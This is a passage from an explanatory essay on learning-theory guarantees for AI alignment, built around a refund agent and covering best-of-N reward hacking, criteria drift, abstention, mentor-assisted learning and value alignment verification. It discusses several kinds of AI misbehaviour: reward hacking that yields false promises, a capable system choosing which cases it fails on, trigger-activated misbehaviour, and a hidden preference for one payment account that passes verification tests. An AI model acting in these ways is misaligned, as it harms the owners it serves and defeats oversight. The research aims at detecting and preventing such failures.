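The simplest remedy is to limit N, the number of candidates. Gui and colleagues used half of their labelled answers to choose a limit for each combination and the other half to test it. Compared with always using 32 candidates, these limits raised correctness by 9.2 percentage points in the six bad combinations, but by less than one point on average across all 65. The method needs answers already known to be right or wrong, and a limit is only reliable up to the number of candidates tested.

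Another option is to choose at random among the high-scoring candidates, with better odds for higher scores, which did about as well in the same experiments. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this on models that control robots and found only a modest improvement, with no single setting that was best throughout. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that combining the scores of several reward models also reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, presumably because models trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

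### When a system can choose its errors

A refund agent that handles 100,000 requests a month with an error rate of 0.1% makes 100 mistakes. If they fall at random and the average refund is $40, the shop can expect to lose at most about $4,000. If the agent could choose where to make its mistakes, all 100 could be payments of $5,000 to a stranger's account, for a loss of $500,000. A test that only counts errors would give the same result in both cases.

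UK AISI's alignment team raises this problem for its own research. It hopes to prove that certain training methods produce honest answers in all but a small fraction ε of cases. Standard learning theory treats those failures as spread randomly over the ordinary stream of cases, but in the worst case for safety, a sufficiently advanced system controls which cases it fails on.

Errors can concentrate in the actions a system chooses even if it has no harmful goal. The agent that sent the highest-scoring of 100 letters had no goal of making false promises, but its search for a high score found them. A more capable system searches more widely, so a small average error offers less protection. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) takes this argument further and proves that, under conditions it describes as natural, almost any objective that depends only on outcomes leads to catastrophe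 if the agent is capable enough.

The same paper proves that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. However, the agent can't use the rest of its abilities, and somebody has to know the right amount. UK AISI's team mentions a different safeguard, averaging over many outputs so that no single one takes effect. Averaging works for an estimate, such as the value of a damaged item, but not for a decision to send money to a particular account. The team says high-stakes uses, where even one dishonest output could do serious harm, still need more robust methods.

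### When the owner's standard changes

Every guarantee so far assumes that the owner has one fixed rule in mind, but people often work out what they want by looking at cases. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this *criteria drift*. In its study, nine people who build products with language models were asked to grade a model's outputs on the simple task of listing up to three well-known people or things mentioned in a tweet. Participants either chose their criteria first, with suggestions from software, or graded some outputs before choosing.

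Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they decided to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. Others had to work out whether "no hashtags" meant the model shouldn't list Nike when the tweet said #Nike, or only that it should drop the symbol. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said.

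A person's labels can stay consistent even after their standard changes. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they thought was fine, because they had failed similar ones earlier. A learner would get consistent evidence of a standard the participant no longer held.

The study was small, and participants had at most 40 minutes with the software, so their criteria might have settled with more time. That is doubtful, according to the paper, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep arriving. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that people adjusted their criteria in a similar way, but suggests that they may have been overfitting to the particular outputs they saw rather than showing real drift. If so, their first criteria could be closer to what they want in general than the revised ones.

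Perception experiments show that people's thresholds can move without any new insight. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked people to pick out abnormal blood cells while the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%. When participants were told after each answer whether they were right, they became less willing to call a cell abnormal. The effect was smaller among medical professionals. Without feedback, there was little or no shift. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that seeing a set of images with few targets, and getting feedback on them, also made people more reluctant to report a target in the next set.

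Without feedback or a clear standard, people can become more willing to label something a target as targets become rare. Lyu and colleagues describe earlier work by Levari and colleagues in which people judged more of the ambiguous research proposals unethical once clearly unethical ones became rare. Lyu and colleagues add that this effect has been weaker and less consistent across studies than the reluctance to report rare targets.

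To the refund agent, a change in the owner's standard looks like a contradiction. If the owner refuses all opened packages for a month and then starts approving those that the customer opened only to check the contents, no single rule may fit the whole log. Treating the old verdicts that conflict with the new standard as random mistakes would be wrong, because they are all refusals. Discarding the old verdicts wastes labels, and an owner who changes something every 200 requests will never provide 269 consistent examples. An agent that asks its own questions needs only 15 to find a list of at most three conditions, so it can easily finish between two changes.

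Software that asks for all the criteria in advance handles changes in the owner's standard badly. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) argues this about tools for grading language models. A better approach is to date every label and, when the standard seems to have changed, show the owner an old case and a new one that conflict. The owner can then say whether the change was deliberate. Answering takes the owner's time, but the agent needs to ask only about old cases where the two standards differ.

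A successful agent may cause some of the drift. If it filters out most fraudulent requests before the owner sees them, fraud becomes rare among the cases the owner reviews. The owner may then start to miss more of the remaining fraud if they learn afterwards which requests were fraudulent. Without that feedback, they may start to see fraud in honest requests. Either way, the owner's new labels would teach the agent a different threshold, which the owner never chose. Mixing a few old, settled cases into each batch would reveal the shift, but the owner would have to label those cases again.

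## What to do while several specifications still fit

Customers expect an answer even when several rules still fit the log. An agent can often give the right answer anyway, because rules that differ on some requests agree on many others.

### Deciding where the surviving rules agree

Suppose the owner's rule requires some combination of a receipt, a purchase less than 30 days old and an unopened package. That makes eight candidate rules, including the one that requires nothing. The owner has given three verdicts so far:

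- Approve a recent, unopened item with a receipt.
- Refuse a recent, unopened item without a receipt.
- Refuse an old, opened item with a receipt.

All eight rules fit the approval. The refusal for the missing receipt eliminates the four rules that don't require one, and the other refusal eliminates the rule that requires only a receipt, which leaves three. The table shows the results of applying these three rules to 100 typical requests.

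| Request | Number | "Receipt and recent" | "Receipt and unopened" | "All three" | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt, recent, unopened | 50 | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| Receipt, recent, opened | 15 | approve | refuse | refuse | refer |
| Receipt, old, unopened | 10 | refuse | approve | refuse | refer |
| Receipt, old, opened | 5 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| No receipt | 20 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

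The agent decides 75 requests and refers 25 to the owner, and it makes no mistakes whichever of the three rules is right. If it followed the majority of the rules instead, it would refuse all 25, which would be wrong 15 times if the owner's rule is "receipt and recent", 10 times if it is "receipt and unopened", and never if it is "all three".

If the agent learns from the owner's replies, it needs at most two referrals. Suppose the first concerns a recent, opened item. If the owner approves it, only "receipt and recent" still fits. If the owner refuses, the reply about the next old, unopened item will leave only one specification.

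*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies an agent that gets a fixed set of randomly drawn labelled examples and learns nothing afterwards. It proves that no strategy that guarantees zero errors can decide more requests than the unanimity rule, which decides a request only when all the specifications that still fit agree on the verdict. If a strategy decides a request on which two of these specifications disagree, the owner's rule might be the one with the opposite verdict, so the guarantee fails. Abstaining when a confidence score is low is common, but it is not the best strategy for guaranteeing zero errors.

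With m random labels and a class of |H| rules, the share of requests that the agent has to refer is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most

(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

The number of labels needed now grows linearly with the number of rules, whereas in the earlier bound on errors it grew only with the logarithm. For lists of at most three conditions, guaranteeing that the system refers at most 5% of requests takes about 475,000 labels, compared with 269 for guaranteeing at most 5% errors. The difference arises because the proof has to cover every set of rules that might survive, and there are up to 2^|H| such sets.

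El-Yaniv and Wiener show that some classes and streams are this bad, up to constants. Others are much easier. For example, if all kinds of request are equally common, 101 random labels have a 95% chance of identifying a short list exactly, after which the agent has no requests left to refer.

For infinite classes there may be no guarantee. Suppose the owner plots each request by price and age, and approves those on one side of a straight line. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a stream of requests that all lie on two arcs bulging towards each other, with the owner's line passing between them. A new request between two labelled neighbours on an arc lies slightly beyond the straight line joining them, so some rule that still fits the labels separates it from both. The agent therefore has to refer every new request, however many labels it has, even though its guesses would soon be right nearly every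 time.

If the requests come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, the share that the agent refers provably shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate. The agent can apply the unanimity test without listing the rules. It adds the new request to its examples, first as an approval and then as a refusal. If a straight line can separate approvals from refusals both times, the rules that still fit disagree about the request.

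### When the agent has to refer almost everything

A dishonest customer may choose requests to exploit the agent, so random labels are not always a fair model. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) lets an adversary choose every request. The agent must answer or say "I don't know", in which case it learns the right answer. A single wrong answer counts as failure, and the aim is to limit how often the agent says "I don't know".

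Each referral under the unanimity rule eliminates at least one candidate, so a class of |H| rules needs at most |H|−1 referrals. With three survivors, the maximum is two, as counted above. For large classes, the number of referrals can be very high.

When an agent is learning a price cut-off, the number of requests it must refer depends heavily on whether they arrive in random order or are chosen by an adversary. The agent refers a request only if its price falls between the most expensive approved item and the cheapest refused one. In a random stream, the t-th request meets this condition only if its price is the closest so far on its side of the cut-off, which has probability at most 2/t. The agent therefore makes at most about 14 referrals on average in the first 1,000 requests. But if the cut-off can be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000, an adversary can request items at $1,000,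 then $999, and continue down a dollar at a time. Each refusal rules out only one possible cut-off, so the agent may have to make 999 referrals.

The *star number* s of a class of rules is the size of the largest set of cases for which the class contains a base rule and, for each case, another rule that differs from the base rule, within the set, only on that case. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) recounts Hanneke's result that referrals become an ever smaller share of random requests, whatever their distribution, if and only if s is finite. There are then at most s·log T referrals over T requests. Price cut-offs have a star number of 2.

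An agent learning a list of conditions can need many referrals when an adversary chooses the requests. Li, Littman and Walsh note that with n attributes, an agent that may guess makes at most n+1 mistakes, while one that may never be wrong can need on the order of 2^(n/2) referrals. The refund agent could need even more. If the owner's list fixes all 30 attributes, the agent could refer about a billion requests before it was sure, just as it could need to ask a billion questions.

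Even if the agent assumes a short list and starts with one approved request, an adversary can force 4,059 referrals by making each customer's request agree with the approved one on only three attributes. When the owner refuses such a request, the refusal may eliminate just one list of three conditions. An agent that chose its own questions needed at most 15.

Allowing even one mistake greatly lowers the limit on referrals. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, give a method that follows the majority of the surviving rules only when few disagree. With 34,281 short lists and one mistake allowed, "few" means fewer than about 185, the square root of the number of lists. Each referral before a mistake therefore eliminates at least that many lists, and a mistake leaves fewer than that many. The agent never guesses again after a mistake, so it makes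 at most about 370 referrals. Adjusting the threshold as lists drop out reduces the limit to about 262.

| Mistakes allowed | Most referrals for 34,281 lists |
|---|---|
| 0 | 34,280 |
| 1 | about 262 |
| 2 | 97 |
| 3 | 54 |
| 15 | 0 |

This is a good trade-off for ordinary refunds, but not if the single mistake could send money to a stranger's account, because the method doesn't account for how serious each mistake is.

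### Giving several answers at once

Instead of deciding or abstaining, an agent can narrow the answer down to a few possibilities. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a learner that lists possible answers and then sees one actual answer. One of the paper's examples is a messaging app that suggests suitable emojis. In the shop, the agent might list "cash or credit" and then see what a trusted clerk offers.

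Each candidate rule allows a set of answers to each request, and the learner lists the answers it considers acceptable. Omitting the observed answer is an *overconfidence* mistake, and including an answer that the true rule forbids is an *underconfidence* mistake. A list with neither mistake is correct, and an agent can safely use any answer on it.

The learner sees its overconfidence mistakes but not its underconfidence mistakes, since a clerk who offers cash doesn't reveal whether credit was also acceptable. This makes learning harder. With yes/no verdicts, following the majority limited mistakes to the logarithm of the number of rules, but Kosoy gives a class of n rules that can force n−1 mistakes in this setting.

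For infinite classes, Kosoy proves that the worst-case number of mistakes over N requests either stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly like √N, or equals N.

An example shows where √N comes from. Suppose there are infinitely many kinds of request, and the owner accepts cash or credit for all but one kind, for which the owner accepts only cash. The agent can list both until the clerk has offered only cash √N times for the same kind. It then lists only cash for that kind, and restores credit if the clerk ever offers it. The exceptional kind causes at most √N underconfidence mistakes. At most √N kinds can appear √N times in N requests, and each causes at most one overconfidence mistake. Over 10,000 requests, the agent therefore makes at most 200 mistakes.

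The same three patterns occur in *apple tasting*, an older problem where the learner gets feedback after only one of its two predictions. For example, a shop that refuses a return never inspects the item. Kosoy shows how to translate any apple-tasting problem into an ambiguous one with the same best possible number of mistakes.

### Building rival rules and choosing between them

Ordinary training of a neural network produces one rule that fits the data, without identifying the others that also fit. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes DivDis, a method that looks for these alternatives. It first trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but disagree on unlabelled cases from new conditions. It then uses a few labels from those conditions to choose between them.

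In the earlier example, the same courier delivered every damaged item in the shop's log. After the shop changes courier, DivDis could use the new, unlabelled requests to find two classifiers, one that responds to damage and one that responds to the courier's logo. If the owner never makes a mistake, one verdict on a request where the classifiers disagree is enough to choose between them. If one verdict in five is wrong, the majority of seven such verdicts picks the better classifier with about 97% probability.

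The paper reports that the method performs substantially better on data that many rules fit, and that it found meaningful complementary features without anyone specifying them. But the method needs unlabelled cases from the new conditions. If the shop trains its agent before it knows that the courier will change, it may have no requests it can use to train the classifiers to disagree.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

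Li, Littman and Walsh developed their framework partly to help agents explore. In their example, an agent repeatedly travels between two points and learns the cost of each stretch of road. It starts on a route that costs 13. It estimates from the costs it has seen that the other routes cost 14, so it never tries them, although one costs only 12. An agent that can identify which costs it hasn't learned would try that route and find that it costs less.

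Trying unknown behaviours is sensible when the worst outcome is minor, such as a slow journey. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that most learning algorithms with guarantees on *regret* (the shortfall from a good benchmark) essentially rely on trying every possible behaviour. They study an agent that can ask a mentor instead. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these chances.

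Even a tiny risk per decision can make a catastrophe likely over many decisions. A refund agent with a 99.999% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each request has only a 37% chance of getting through 100,000 requests without one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that the agent's total excess risk compared with the mentor must shrink towards zero as the planned number of decisions grows, so an agent that will make more decisions has to be more careful with each one.

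Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm that can ask a mentor for help either keeps asking or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But their algorithm can learn safely if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn when mistakes are harmless. As the number of decisions grows, both its regret and the share of decisions on which it asks for help approach zero.

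The basic method is for the agent to act on its own in situations close to ones it has already asked a mentor about, and to ask in all others. The agent never observes how risky its actions were, so it learns only from the mentor's replies. It can't become safer than the mentor this way, because the guarantee is only that it avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does.

Asking for help also affects training. AISI notes that when a system declines the hardest cases, its answers to those cases are missing from training. It asks for methods that let a system decline unsafe or uncertain cases while the overseer still learns as much as possible.

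### Bounds on a reward that nobody observes

People often care about facts that an agent can't see. AISI calls goals that depend on such facts *hidden rewards*, and gives suffering and biodiversity as examples. A shop owner may want to refund items that broke in transit, but the agent sees only a customer's photo.

In AISI's formulation, the true reward function, R*, depends on an unobserved state of the world, S. The agent gets observations, takes actions and may receive a few labels, such as comparisons. AISI then poses three open questions.

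More labels do not always identify R*. Suppose the owner judges refund requests from the photos alone, and none of the photos are misleading. "Refund items that broke in transit" and "refund items whose photo shows damage" then both fit every label, however many the owner gives. The two rules differ when a customer sends a photo of somebody else's broken kettle. The owner could separate them by inspecting returned items before labelling, as long as some photos are misleading.

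AISI next asks how many labels are enough to learn R* to a given accuracy when R* is identifiable. In the kettle example, the number depends on how often returns have misleading photos, because only those returns distinguish the two rules. A general answer would have to account for how often the observations fail to match the hidden facts.

The remaining question is whether an agent that can't identify R* could still bound it tightly enough to rule out catastrophic actions. If the agent has a set of reward functions that fit its evidence, it can take the lowest and highest values they give each action. The values in this table are invented.

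| Action | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to the original card | −40 | 30 |
| Store credit | −10 | 20 |
| Refund to a new account | −5,000 | 30 |

If the owner considers any reward below −1,000 catastrophic, the agent can avoid refunds to new accounts without knowing the exact reward of any action. If the lower bounds for all actions were −5,000, they would be too loose to help, and the agent would have to refer the request.

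To choose among the remaining actions, the agent can use the method of Lazzati and Metelli, which minimizes the worst-case loss. Suppose two reward functions still fit. One values a refund at 10 and a refusal at −10, and the other reverses these values. Both value store credit at 7. The method selects store credit because it falls short of the best action by only 3 under either function, while a refund or a refusal could fall short by 20.

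Similarly, Lazzati and Metelli point out that when the output is itself a reward function, the one with the smallest worst-case error may not fit the feedback. They also acknowledge that some problems have no robust solution because even the smallest worst-case loss is too large. The options are then to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

### Testing a system that already exists

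Checking whether a finished agent's values are acceptable to its owner can take far fewer questions than learning those values from scratch. Brown and colleagues study this problem in *Value Alignment Verification* (2020). They call a system exactly aligned with a person in a given environment if every policy that is best under the system's reward function is also best under the person's.

Suppose the agent's reward depends only on customer satisfaction and cost, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The owner would pay up to $10 for one extra point of satisfaction. Every decision in the shop is between two options, one of which costs more and satisfies the customer more. The decisions closest to the owner's limit cost $9 and $12 per extra point.

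The owner can ask the agent about just those two. If the agent would pay $9 but not $12, its limit is somewhere between them. No other decision in the shop falls in that range, so the agent agrees with the owner on every decision. Two questions are enough even if there are thousands of decisions to make.

Brown and colleagues prove that efficient exact tests of this kind are possible if the tester has any one of four kinds of access:

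- the weights in the system's reward function
- the reward it gives to particular states
- the long-run values it gives to states and actions
- its preferences between whole sequences of behaviour

With access to long-run values, the tester can first recover the weights. This takes at most d(b + 1) questions, where d is the number of independent features and b is the largest number of states that an action can lead to. For five features and at most three possible next states, the limit is 20 questions.

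The proof assumes that the system is rational, meaning it acts as well as possible according to its reward function. It also assumes that this function is a weighted sum of the same features the person cares about. The tester needs to know the person's weights. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a thesis that describes the proposal as a driver's test, notes that Brown and colleagues also offer approximate tests for simulated grids and tasks with continuous actions.

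These assumptions are hard for a language model to meet, because it may have no single reward function that explains its behaviour. It may also behave differently in use than its answers to test questions suggest, as did the models that misbehaved only after a trigger.

### When the intended rule is not among the survivors

The most serious objection to all these methods is that the right rule may not be among the candidates. In the discussion under *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, one commenter suspects that success depends mostly on the choice of hypothesis class. The reply concedes that learning by well-chosen questions works very badly if the class doesn't contain the wanted rule.

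Suppose the shop's owner actually requires a receipt and either a recent purchase or an unopened package. This rule fits the first three verdicts, but it isn't one of the eight candidates. The agent refers a recent, opened item to the owner, who approves it. Only the candidate "receipt and recent" still fits, so the agent stops asking. It then wrongly refuses every old, unopened item with a receipt, which is ten requests in 100.

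If the agent had asked the owner about both kinds of disputed request before it updated its rules, the owner's two approvals would have eliminated all three remaining rules. Li, Littman and Walsh note that an empty version space shows that the right rule was not among the candidates. But an agent that asks only when its rules disagree may never get the evidence that would eliminate every candidate.

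Referring some unanimous decisions to the owner as well is a safeguard that takes little effort. If the owner checks a random 5% of them, they will find the first wrongly refused item after 200 requests on average, by which time about 19 other customers will have been wrongly refused. That delay is tolerable for ordinary refunds, but random checks are useless if the first mistake is catastrophic.

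Considering a wider class of rules also helps. Li, Littman and Walsh show how to run learners with different classes side by side and refer a request to the owner whenever any learner cannot make a prediction or two predictions differ. The total number of referrals is at most the sum of the learners' separate limits, plus one for each class after the first. At least one class must still contain the owner's rule.

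Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop that requirement. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that may abstain can perform as well as the best rule in its class on the cases it decides, and that it refers a smaller share of cases as it gets more data. Their exact strategy is computationally hard, so they use an approximation. But the best rule in the class may be a poor one. In the earlier example with unrecorded gifts, the best rule refused every opened package and was wrong about 12% of all requests.

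*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares such an agent with an ideal one that refers exactly the cases it would get wrong. Its bound on the difference has three parts: uncertainty about the right label given what the agent can see, errors in the agent's estimate of that uncertainty, and failure to rank the cases correctly. In the gift example, the ideal agent would refer 12% of requests. A real agent can't tell which opened packages were gifts, so to avoid the same mistakes it would have to refer every request involving an opened package, which is 40% of all requests.

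Kosoy's guarantees also require the true rule to be in the class. Extending them to cases where it isn't is an open problem, and Kosoy reports that preliminary attempts suggest the usual methods don't work. With DivDis, a few labels can show which classifier is better without showing that either is good. The owner can test the better one on further random requests from the new conditions.

An agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations depends on the features it uses to judge familiarity. If the shop doesn't record whether a refund goes to a new account, a fraudulent request can look identical to one the mentor has already approved, and the agent will pay without asking. AISI lists a guarantee for this kind of case as an open problem. The guarantee would have to hold even when the environment contains irreversible traps and lies outside the set the learner considers. AISI suggests password-guessing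 games as the standard test.

Bounds on a hidden reward fail in the same way if the true reward function isn't among the candidates, since the lower bound for a catastrophic action may then be far too high. The two-question test fails if the agent also values something other than satisfaction and cost. For example, an agent that gave extra weight to payments into one account could answer both questions correctly. A third question that mentioned the account could reveal this preference, but only if the tester had reason to suspect that the account mattered.
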